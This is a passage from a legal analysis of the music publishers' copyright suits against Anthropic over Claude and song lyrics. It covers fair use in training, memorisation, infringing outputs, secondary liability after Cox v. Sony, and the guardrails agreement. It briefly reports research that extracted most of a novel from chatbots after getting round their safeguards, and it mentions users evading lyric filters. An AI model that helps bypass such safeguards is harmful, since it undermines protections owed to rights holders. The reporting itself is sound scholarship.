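4. The use is commercial, and a commercial use with the same purpose as the original is unlikely to be fair.

Anthropic disputes the first three. The second matters most because the third and fourth carry much less weight if training had a different purpose from the songs.

### What counts as the use

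The publishers define the use as training Claude on their lyrics specifically. They say Anthropic has no evidence that those lyrics helped Claude write computer code, solve equations or interpret radiology images. They criticise Alsup and Chhabria for considering how developers used text in general, without asking what the plaintiffs' own books contributed.

Anthropic defines a use by the act involved, so it treats copying a lyric to train Claude and Claude's writing out a lyric in an answer as separate uses. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's September 2026 reply, the company accuses the publishers of merging the two, contrary to *Warhol*.

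The publishers and Anthropic each draw only the distinctions that help their case. The publishers consider lyrics separately from the rest of the training data, but they treat training and outputs together. Anthropic separates training from outputs and groups lyrics with everything else it collected.

*Warhol* supports Anthropic's argument for judging the acts separately. The Supreme Court ruled only on the 2016 licence and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the images. But the acts can't be separated completely, because a developer trains a model in order to use it. A judge therefore has to consider what the finished model does before deciding what the training was for, as Alsup and Chhabria both did.

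The wording of *Warhol* supports the publishers' view that the lyrics should be considered separately from other text, while earlier decisions about large-scale copying support Anthropic. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Lee, considered how Google's image search as a whole served the public, not whether Google needed any particular photograph. The publishers say courts must now re-examine decisions of that period, but the Supreme Court did not overrule *Perfect 10*.

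A rule requiring a separate purpose for every work would also be very hard to apply to a dataset of billions of works. But Lee could ask why Anthropic trained on lyrics without asking about each song, because lyrics are a recognisable category with their own licensing market.

### Why Anthropic trained on lyrics

The publishers say that Anthropic intended three uses for lyrics: reproducing them on request, combining them with other text, and writing new ones. Their argument is strongest for reproduction, because someone who gets a song's lyrics from Claude has no need to visit a licensed lyric site, so Claude and the site serve the same purpose. For altered lyrics, the publishers cite the Supreme Court's comparison with a commercial remix, which needs a licence even if it adds something new. For new lyrics, they give the example of an advertiser who asks Claude for a jingle instead of paying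 a songwriter.

The publishers cite Anthropic's internal records as evidence that it wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics. Anthropic, however, says in its April 2026 motion, as PayAuthors summarises it, that it trained Claude on the lyrics together with billions of other copyrighted works, and that the lyrics were swept up in text from the web. It adds in its reply that it did not seek lyrics out, and that they were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered. *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares Claude's training to the way people learn from reading, much as Alsup did.

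Lee could choose between these accounts partly by looking at which stage of training used the lyrics. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from a very large, general collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples to make it a useful assistant. Lyrics in a general web collection fit Anthropic's account well. But if the company's fine-tuning examples included requests for lyrics, with the lyrics as the correct answer, that would strongly support the publishers. Lee could also decide that different copies had different purposes, as Alsup did when he separated the pirated library from the training copies.

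Anthropic makes two further, weaker arguments about purpose. It says it had no reason to train Claude to reproduce lyrics, because lyrics are free online. However, people like to get many things from chatbots that are free elsewhere. Anthropic also points to Claude's guardrails, the filters and training meant to stop it from giving out protected text. These are good evidence that the company did not want Claude to reproduce lyrics, but only from the time it adopted them. The publishers say it did so after the fact. Anthropic says it has long had guardrails and later strengthened them.

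*Warhol* limits how much either side can gain from evidence of intention. The Supreme Court called the question of purpose an "objective inquiry into what use was made", a passage the publishers quote. The publishers' evidence from Anthropic's records is partly about what its staff wanted, and so is Anthropic's statement that it was teaching a model how language works. What Claude does with lyrics should count for more. It can reproduce or imitate them, but it also does many things that have nothing to do with songs.

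The publishers' argument under the first factor is hardest to make for new lyrics. Alsup found training transformative because a model can write new text. If new lyrics served the same purpose as the publishers' songs, new stories would serve the same purpose as a novelist's books, and he did not accept that. Chhabria took competition from new text very seriously, but he considered it under the fourth factor, which concerns the market. The publishers respond that *Warhol* connects purpose with substitution, so a use that replaces the original can hardly be transformative. Lee could accept that for copied lyrics and still leave the effect of new ones to the fourth factor.

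### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

Anthropic has weakened its position in one way by minimising the importance of lyrics. If lyrics were a tiny and accidental part of the data, Claude could seemingly have done without them. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers used this point in August 2026 to argue that a company with no particular need for a work has no justification for copying it.

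The publishers' reasoning comes from cases about parody. A parodist has to borrow from a song to make fun of it, which gives the borrowing a justification. A comedian who uses the same tune to mock something else could have chosen another tune or written one. The publishers argue that Anthropic is like this comedian because it had no reason to use their songs in particular.

According to PayAuthors, Anthropic replied in September that it could not build a general-purpose model without gathering almost all the public text on the internet. By that account, it needed the collection as a whole, and lyrics were part of it.

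Both positions lead to awkward results if applied to every copyright owner. A developer could do without almost any single work in a dataset this large. If that were enough to defeat fair use, each owner could win separately, even if training on the whole collection was justified. But if needing all text justifies copying each part of it, no owner could object that their work was not needed, even if the developer could easily have left it out.

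Anthropic could have excluded well-known lyric sites from its training data by their web addresses. Lyrics quoted in reviews, forum posts and blogs would be harder to find, though a developer could compare its data with a licensed lyric database. The publishers say Anthropic can simply stop training on their lyrics if it doesn't need them. The most direct test of that need would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with lyrics and one without, and compare their performance on tasks unrelated to songs.

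The legal importance of need also depends on the purpose of the training. In *Warhol*, the Court said that a separate justification matters particularly when the new use and the original have the same or very similar purposes. If Lee agrees with Anthropic that training served a different purpose, a lack of need for these lyrics would count for less. If she agrees with the publishers about purpose, Anthropic would need a justification, and the only one it has offered is its need for almost all public text.

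### Commercial use and human authorship

Anthropic sells access to Claude, and the publishers' motion puts the company's value at $380 billion. The publishers say that Alsup ignored this commercial purpose when he considered training, and that Chhabria mentioned Meta's commercial aims but gave them no weight. *Warhol* does require a judge to weigh commercial purpose against the degree of transformation.

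That requirement helps the publishers less than they suggest. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's commercial parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature matters. The Court did not abandon that principle in *Warhol*. So Anthropic's revenue matters mainly if Lee finds the use only modestly transformative or not transformative at all.

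The publishers also argue more broadly that copyright exists to encourage human creativity, and that Anthropic undermines that purpose by copying songs to build a machine that imitates them. They cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. But that case didn't address what a copyright owner can prevent. A use can be fair even if it doesn't create a copyrightable work, as Google's image search shows. Many people also use Claude to help with their own writing.

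### The nature of the songs and the amount copied

The second factor favours the publishers. In *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), about a karaoke device that displayed lyrics on a screen, the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics "within the core of copyright protection". Lee has to follow that decision. But the second factor does little to distinguish songs from novels, which are just as creative. Alsup and Chhabria both found that it favoured the authors but still ruled that the training was fair.

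Under the third factor, the publishers say Anthropic copied all or nearly all of each lyric. The developers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had copied whole books, and neither judge counted that against them. Alsup found the amount reasonable given how much text training requires. Chhabria reasoned that a whole book trains a model better than half of one. That reasoning also applies to lyrics if training is the relevant purpose. If Lee decides instead that Anthropic wanted Claude to reproduce songs, copying them in full would weigh against fair use.

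Fifty words are a negligible part of most novels but could be a song's whole chorus, so a short passage in a model's output is much more significant when it comes from a song. The difference in length has little bearing on training, since the developer copies the complete work in either case.

Anthropic could also argue that it copied only the words of each composition, not the music. That would probably not help it much, because the words are a substantial part of most songs and publishers license them separately.

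### The outside briefs

Several groups that are not parties to the case have asked to file amicus briefs to help the court decide it. *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists two supporting the publishers and four supporting Anthropic. The site's author took part in one of the briefs supporting Anthropic, from a group of copyright law professors.

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) joined several artists' and songwriters' groups in a brief supporting the publishers. The Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers joined another brief on the publishers' side. The book trade has an interest in how Lee interprets *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because a ruling that limits how those decisions apply to songs could help authors too.

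The music industry's most useful point is that developers can license songs fairly easily. Large publishers control millions of them, and lyric aggregators already supply lyrics from many catalogues at once. Book rights are more scattered, and authors often keep some of them. The relative ease of licensing songs makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that it had no practical choice but to copy lyrics without permission. Anthropic can reply that if training is fair use, it doesn't need a licence, however easy one would be to get.

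The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed in support of Anthropic. It has long argued publicly that training is a form of analysis, and that requiring payment would limit AI development to the few companies that can afford it. The second argument has merit as policy, but Anthropic could afford to pay. The publishers also say they have licensed songs to smaller developers, including Udio and KLAY.

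*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) may be the best authority for the professors' side. Accolade copied the code of Sega's video games to find out how to make its own games work on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use, even though Accolade had copied whole programs, because the copies were a step towards games that did not infringe. Anthropic can describe training in much the same way. But Accolade had no other way to get the unprotected technical information it needed, whereas Anthropic says it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics.

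### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The publishers gained new support on 29 September 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against a developer on fair use in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The developer, Ross Intelligence, was a small company, now closed, that had built a search engine for legal research to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw.

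The copying in that case involved headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors attach to judges' opinions. Ross used them as follows:

1. Ross hired another company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions.
2. LegalEase's writers based many of the questions on headnotes, which they found "an easy way" to frame them.
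3. They labelled each passage as a great, good, topical or irrelevant answer. The great ones were most often the passages that Westlaw linked to the headnote.
4. Ross trained its system on the memos so that it could learn which passages answer a given question.

Ross's finished search engine returned passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and created no new text. The court still held that Ross's use was not fair, finding that Ross had hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". Its decision upheld Bibas's (2025) ruling on 2,243 headnotes in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*.

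The publishers had already relied on Bibas's ruling in their March motion. They argue that Anthropic, like Ross, copied protected material to develop a competing product. Ross lost even though its search engine did not show users the headnotes, which helps the publishers because it means a developer can lose on fair use without reproducing anyone's work in its outputs. Bibas also declined to apply *Sega* and similar decisions, partly because Ross did not have to copy the headnotes to reach the ideas behind them, and the publishers can argue the same about Anthropic and their lyrics.

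In other respects Anthropic's position is better than Ross's. Ross advertised its only product as an alternative to Westlaw, while Claude has many uses. LegalEase's writers chose the headnotes deliberately, while Anthropic says it collected lyrics along with everything else. The Third Circuit also said it was not deciding a case about generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other AI cases to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately.

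In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) took the rights holders' side on the decision, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, criticised the court's treatment of both fair use and merger in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. The merger objection has some force for a one-sentence statement of law, but it wouldn't help Anthropic much, because there are many ways to write a song about a subject such as heartbreak.

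Ross asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). For now, the ruling binds federal trial courts in the Third Circuit (Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware). Lee, who sits in California, can disagree with it.

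### Other authors' cases

As of early December 2026, courts appear to have issued no further fair use rulings in authors' cases since *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In July, University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) summarized AI training decisions, including those two rulings and the one by Bibas.

Several cases could produce another fair use ruling. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary Judgment Calendar for AI copyright cases* (2026) gave 30 October as the hearing date in the *Mosaic* litigation, in which authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML in Lee's district. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief for the defendants there too, jointly with the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has the combined cases against OpenAI, where the final summary judgment briefs were due on 6 November, according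 to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Authors are also suing the chipmaker Nvidia, and the last briefs in that case were due on 4 December.

Lee would have to follow a Ninth Circuit ruling, but Anthropic settled with the authors in *Bartz*, one of the cases likely to lead to such a ruling. *Concord I* may therefore become the first case in which the Ninth Circuit considers training on creative works.

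### The October 2026 hearings

Lee heard a full day of argument on the cross-motions on 21 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case.

The "mash-up" remark bears on one of the publishers' clearest claims under *Warhol*, because they compare mash-up lyrics to unlicensed remixes. If Lee thinks some mash-ups may be fair use, she may want to examine different kinds of output separately, which would make it harder for the publishers to win on everything at once. That would not necessarily help Anthropic with complete lyrics, and a judge's comments at a hearing often differ from the ruling.

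EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that lawyers for both sides returned to what Claude does with lyrics. Matt Oppenheim, for the publishers, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim that demand for their songs was under threat. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, said training was transformative and led to new content. The company says training helps Claude understand language for work in science, business and education.

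Oppenheim's figure shows that people use Claude to write songs, but it is hard to interpret without the total number of requests in the same period. Even a large total would not settle the legal question, because under the publishers' approach Claude's other uses matter only if lyrics contributed to them, while under Anthropic's they show what the training was for.

The second hearing, on 30 October, was meant for the remaining motions about expert witnesses, but fair use came up again. This time Lee was less receptive to Anthropic. She called its fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reports, and said her inability to get clear answers about the categories of output was an "overarching concern".

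Her complaint concerns a weakness in Anthropic's approach. The company wants Lee to judge training separately from outputs, but it also relies on Claude's new and useful outputs to show that training is transformative. If those outputs count in its favour, Anthropic has to explain why outputs that copy lyrics should not count against it. The publishers have a similar difficulty, because they need to show which outputs prove that Anthropic trained on lyrics for an improper purpose.

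Lee did not rule at the first hearing and appears not to have decided the cross-motions by early December 2026. Her 4 November ruling in *Concord II* probably did not settle whether training on lyrics is fair use. She could rule that the training was fair use and still find that Anthropic infringed when Claude reproduced a song, or she could send disputed facts about purpose and outputs to a jury.

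## When a model reproduces lyrics

Even if training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic may have infringed each time Claude reproduced them in an answer. The music publishers have much stronger evidence of copied outputs than the authors had in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. Anthropic's main reply is that the users who requested the lyrics made the copies, and that many of those users were working for the publishers.

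### How a model memorises a text

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. One pass over a text changes the weights only slightly, and other texts change them in different ways. If the same text appears thousands of times, the adjustments add up, and the model may give nearly all the probability to the correct token at every step. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that the model retains the text in a recoverable form. They call an output that repeats the text word for word, or nearly so, regurgitation.

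Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. A hit song's lyrics appear in almost identical form on many lyric sites, as well as in forum posts, reviews and fan pages, and the chorus repeats within the song itself. Developers try to remove duplicates, but a filter that compares whole pages can miss the same lyrics surrounded by different advertisements and comments. Novels still in copyright rarely appear in full on the open web, although people often quote famous passages from them.

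Short texts are also easier to reproduce exactly than long ones. The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token. If that probability is always 99.9%, a lyric of 300 tokens comes out perfectly about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). For a novel of 100,000 tokens, the chance is less than one in 10⁴³. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because developers can set a model to favour its likeliest tokens, a model can get one word wrong and still reproduce the rest, and a user can ask for a book in instalments. But a model still has to memorise a novel far more thoroughly than a lyric before anyone can extract the whole text.

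### What researchers have recovered

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of books. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can read the probabilities it assigns to text directly, without waiting for a passage to appear in an answer. The team divided each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

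Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, it had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token. The figure was only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, which helps explain why the *Kadrey* plaintiffs could extract so little of their own work from Llama. Even within the same model, a finding about one book is weak evidence about another.

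Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers keep the weights private and add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) tested four in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book they had recovered in long, nearly exact blocks. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

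| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking, and all four models are now well out of date. Still, the Claude result is awkward for Anthropic because it means a model can retain nearly all of a novel while ordinary users see no sign of it. Safeguards can stop a model from reproducing a text without removing it from the model's weights. Harry Potter is exceptionally famous, but so are many of the songs in the publishers' suits, and they are far shorter.

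### The publishers' tests of Claude

In their March 2026 motion in *Concord I*, Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs in the suit when their investigators asked for them. They had a linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compare Claude's answers with the original lyrics. They add that Claude often named the song it was reproducing. They argue that the texts are "strikingly similar", a legal standard for works so alike that copying is the only plausible explanation. It is hard to see how Anthropic could dispute that for a complete lyric under its own title.

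The publishers also say that Claude reproduced their lyrics in response to dozens of prompts that did not directly request them. In one example from their 2023 complaint, someone asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly and Claude answered with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". Such prompts matter to the dispute over who made the copy, because a user who wants an original song has not chosen to copy an existing one.

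A result of 499 out of 499 does not show that Claude would reproduce any song on request, because the publishers chose which works to sue over and a model is most likely to memorise well-known songs. Some of the evidence is also too old to be a good guide to the models Anthropic sells now. Six answers that BMG relies on in its own suit come from a 2023 declaration by the *Concord I* investigator, according to Anthropic's account in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

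According to PayAuthors, Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts. At a hearing in December 2025, the company asked for the prompts and answers from the investigators' tests. The publishers called this an overbroad third attempt to get around the protection for material that lawyers prepare for litigation, Law360 reported. The full set could help Anthropic if it included many refusals or showed that investigators needed repeated attempts to get a lyric from Claude.

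The objection does little to weaken the evidence that Claude had memorised the songs, because an investigator who types a song's title has not supplied its words. The publishers cite several earlier decisions in which courts accepted copies supplied to a plaintiff's investigator as proof of infringement, including one about TickBox, a device for streaming films. The court there treated the investigator's access to the films as evidence that customers had access too.

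The objection is stronger on the extent of the infringement. Publishers can't use their investigators' prompts to show how many customers asked for lyrics or how many lyrics they received. These prompts also weaken any claim that depends on infringement by users, because a publisher's agent who copies the publisher's song with its permission is not infringing.

### Which outputs infringe

The publishers' motion covers at least three kinds of output, and the legal answer differs for each.

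**Complete or nearly complete lyrics** are the easiest for the publishers to prove. Writing out a protected lyric without permission is reproduction, even if a few words are wrong. The publishers also quote Amodei's statement that models "shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". His opinion doesn't settle the law, but it makes these answers harder for Anthropic to defend as fair use. The publishers also cite *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that a magazine had infringed by printing about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. Some answers could still be fair use, such as quoting two lines for a teacher who wants a metaphor explained. That defence would depend on the request and on how much Claude quoted, so it can't cover 499 songs at once.

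Partial copies and mash-ups, such as a real verse followed by invented lines, a garbled lyric, or two songs combined, need closer comparison with the originals. To prove infringement, the publishers must show that the answer copies a substantial amount of protected expression. A title or a stock phrase such as "I love you, baby" would not be enough on its own, but a distinctive chorus could be.

If an answer does take that much, Anthropic would need a defence such as fair use, which the Ninth Circuit has rejected for one mash-up. The book at issue in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, combined Dr. Seuss's drawings and verse style with characters from *Star Trek*. The court found that the book did not comment on or make fun of Dr. Seuss's work, and held that it was not fair use. The decision binds Lee, but it doesn't rule out every mash-up. She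 suggested in October that some "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, which is easiest to reconcile with the decision if she meant parodies or answers that borrow very little.

New lyrics in the style of an existing song usually don't infringe if they repeat none of its protected wording, since copyright doesn't protect style. The publishers' complaint that these lyrics compete with their songs can count against fair use for training, even if the new lyrics are lawful.

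The boundary between style and expression is not always clear. In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", although a dissenting judge complained that the majority had let the Gaye family protect a musical style. That dispute concerned music. Written words are simpler to compare because a reader can check whether two texts share them.

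### Who makes the copy

In the Ninth Circuit, a direct infringer must have engaged in "volitional conduct". The phrase suggests intention, but the court held in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that it concerns causation. The defendant has to be the direct cause of the copying, and running a system that other people use to copy is not enough by itself. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the court said that an owner can satisfy this test by showing that the defendant did one of the following:

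- exercised control over the copying, beyond the general operation of its website;
- selected the material to upload, download, transmit or store; or
- instigated the copying, storage or distribution.

Anthropic has relied on this rule since early in the case. Anthropic (2024) opposed a preliminary injunction by arguing that the publishers themselves had engaged in the volitional conduct behind the outputs they complained of. Its April 2026 motion applies the argument to users generally. If the person who enters the prompt makes the copy, customers made some of the copies and the publishers' agents made others.

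The best precedent for Anthropic is *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2014). Dish supplied a digital recorder that could save every prime-time programme on the main networks. The Ninth Circuit held that the customer who switched the feature on made the copies, even though Dish had designed the system and decided some details, such as how long it kept the recordings. A customer who asks Claude for the words to "Eye of the Tiger" seems to be doing much the same thing.

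The publishers answer that Anthropic selected the lyrics when it assembled its training data, stored them on its servers and built a system that sends them to users. They rely on *VHT* and on *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), in which a California trial court held that a company's automated steps could still be volitional because it had designed its software to perform them.

Their distinction from Dish is a good one. Dish's recorder saved whatever the networks broadcast, while Claude can write out a song only because Anthropic trained it on text containing the words. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar line in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He wrote that a photocopier and a video-on-demand service both respond automatically to their users, but only the video service chooses the content, so only its operator is directly liable. Lee has to decide which of the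 two Claude resembles more. Anthropic did choose its sources, but it says it gathered lyrics incidentally along with nearly all the public text on the web, which is much less selective than picking films for a catalogue.

The publishers have a stronger argument when the prompt doesn't name the song. Somebody who asks for a song about Buddy Holly and receives "American Pie" did not choose it and may not recognise it. The publishers argue that blaming such users would "penalize those users for infringements they never requested and could not control". Lee could reasonably conclude that Anthropic caused those copies and that users caused the ones they asked for by title.

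She could also treat the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies, as a Munich court has done under German law. That would avoid part of the problem, because Anthropic made the model without any user's involvement. But Alsup made the same assumption about books in *Bartz* and still found fair use.

### The secondary claims

If Lee decides that users make the copies, the publishers would normally rely on secondary liability. They can no longer do so in *Concord I* because they gave up both of their secondary claims in April 2026, after a year and a half of argument over them.

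Lee first dismissed the claims in March 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) reports that she found no specific allegations of infringement by third parties, which both claims required. For the contributory claim, she also found too little to suggest that Anthropic knew about any such infringement. The publishers had described what unidentified users "can" do with Claude, as Complete Music Update (2025) puts it, but had not clearly alleged that any had done it. Lee accepted that Anthropic could benefit financially from infringement, and she let the publishers try again.

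They filed an amended complaint in April 2025, and this time the claims survived. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), issued on 6 October, Lee based her ruling on the contributory claim on allegations about Claude's guardrails. The publishers alleged that:

1. Anthropic adopted guardrails before the suit because it had detected particular instances of infringement.
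2. It collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including answers that copied lyrics, in order to improve the guardrails.
3. It received a notice whenever a request for lyrics set them off.
4. It studied how users tried to avoid them and when they failed.

Lee held that these allegations, if true, meant that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic said they were "not true", but Lee had to accept them at that stage. Under her reasoning, a developer that watched closely for infringement would learn more about it and so face a greater risk of liability. The publishers' allegations fit poorly with their later motion, which criticises Anthropic for adopting copyright guardrails "after-the-fact". The publishers' complaint called the early guardrails "limited", so they may not be counting them.

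On vicarious infringement, Anthropic disputed only whether it had a direct financial interest in the copying. The publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid for both the requests and the answers, and that the lyrics helped attract customers. Lee found these allegations sufficient.

### *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court changed the law on contributory infringement on 25 March 2026, two days after the publishers asked for summary judgment. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for failing to deal with subscribers who pirated songs, and had won a $1 billion verdict in 2019. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. A service provider is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service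 Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it.

The ruling removed most of the support for Lee's October decision. She had applied the Ninth Circuit's older test, under which the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it. After *Cox*, such knowledge is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not the narrower rule. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she would have kept liability for materially contributing to infringement.

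The publishers could have tried to meet the new standard by arguing inducement, since they say Anthropic trained Claude so that it could answer requests for lyrics. But it would have been very hard to show that Anthropic tailored Claude to infringement, because people mostly use it for other things.

The publishers instead abandoned their contributory and vicarious claims permanently in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), dated 20 April. They had told Anthropic the day before, when its own motion for summary judgment was nearly due. Anthropic declined to agree to the withdrawal and asked Lee to rule in its favour on both claims. In an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 24 April, Lee pointed out that federal rules don't let a plaintiff drop individual claims by notice. She told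 the two sides to agree on a withdrawal by 15 May, and the publishers to ask for permission to amend their complaint if they could not.

The publishers' notice gives no reason for the withdrawal. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) says it was "likely because of the Cox ruling", a reasonable inference given the timing. In its motion, Anthropic calls *Cox* "fatal" to the contributory claim, arguing that it never encouraged users to generate infringing outputs and that Claude has substantial lawful uses.

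*Cox* explains less well why the publishers dropped their vicarious claim. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that the Supreme Court considered only contributory liability in that case, because an appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox. The publishers may have had other reasons. A vicarious claim would have required proof that actual customers infringed, and it would have fitted awkwardly with the publishers' main position, that Anthropic makes the copies itself.

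The publishers later dropped the vicarious claim from *Concord II* too. The more immediate cause was Lee's April order, which noted that the claim repeated "nearly verbatim" the allegations behind the one the publishers were abandoning in *Concord I*, and told the parties to discuss withdrawing it. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, traces the decision "straight back" to the Supreme Court. This second withdrawal was without prejudice, so the publishers could in principle bring the claim back.

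BMG seems to have narrowed its case in the same way. Its original complaint had five counts, and the claim about song credits is now the third, so BMG has most likely dropped the two secondary claims. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), published on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that news publishers led by Advance Local Media have also dropped their contributory claims against the AI developer Cohere. The site expects most of the remaining contributory claims against AI companies to fail or disappear.

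In *Concord I*, the publishers' claim over outputs depends entirely on whether Lee finds that Anthropic made the copies. If she finds that users made them, Anthropic would owe nothing for the outputs, however closely they match the songs.

### The guardrails agreement and newer models

When the publishers first sued, they asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Claude from giving out their lyrics while the case continued. The two sides settled that part of the request in an agreement dated 30 December 2024, which the court approved in January 2025. The law firm Pillsbury describes it as a partial injunction. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as it does not make them materially less effective. The publishers can report failures, and Anthropic must investigate and reply. Because of the agreement,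 Lee's March 2025 order refusing an injunction dealt only with training, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* notes.

A developer can add guardrails by training the model to decline requests for lyrics, screening users' prompts, or checking answers against a collection of protected texts before users see them. None of these methods is perfect, and the publishers allege that lyrics have continued to get through and that some users have found ways around the protections. The agreement gives the publishers a way to have such failures fixed, but it does not settle whether Anthropic infringed before or after January 2025.

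Anthropic now uses the guardrails as part of its defence in the later suits. On 13 October 2026, it asked Lee to dismiss BMG's direct infringement claim over outputs from every Claude model released after the original *Concord* complaint of October 2023. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues that all six of BMG's examples date from 2023 and that BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails. Anthropic did not ask Lee to dismiss the claims over outputs from earlier models or over copying for training. The hearing is set for 24 February 2027.

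Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about the newer models. An answer from a 2023 model is poor evidence of what a much later one does, especially if the developer has added protections since. In *Concord II*, Anthropic similarly complained that the publishers had no example of an infringing output for any of the 20,517 works originally listed, and the dismissal of 4 November probably included that claim. BMG can reply that companies usually build new models from much of the same data, so a later Claude has probably memorised the same songs. But memorisation alone doesn't prove that any user received a copy.

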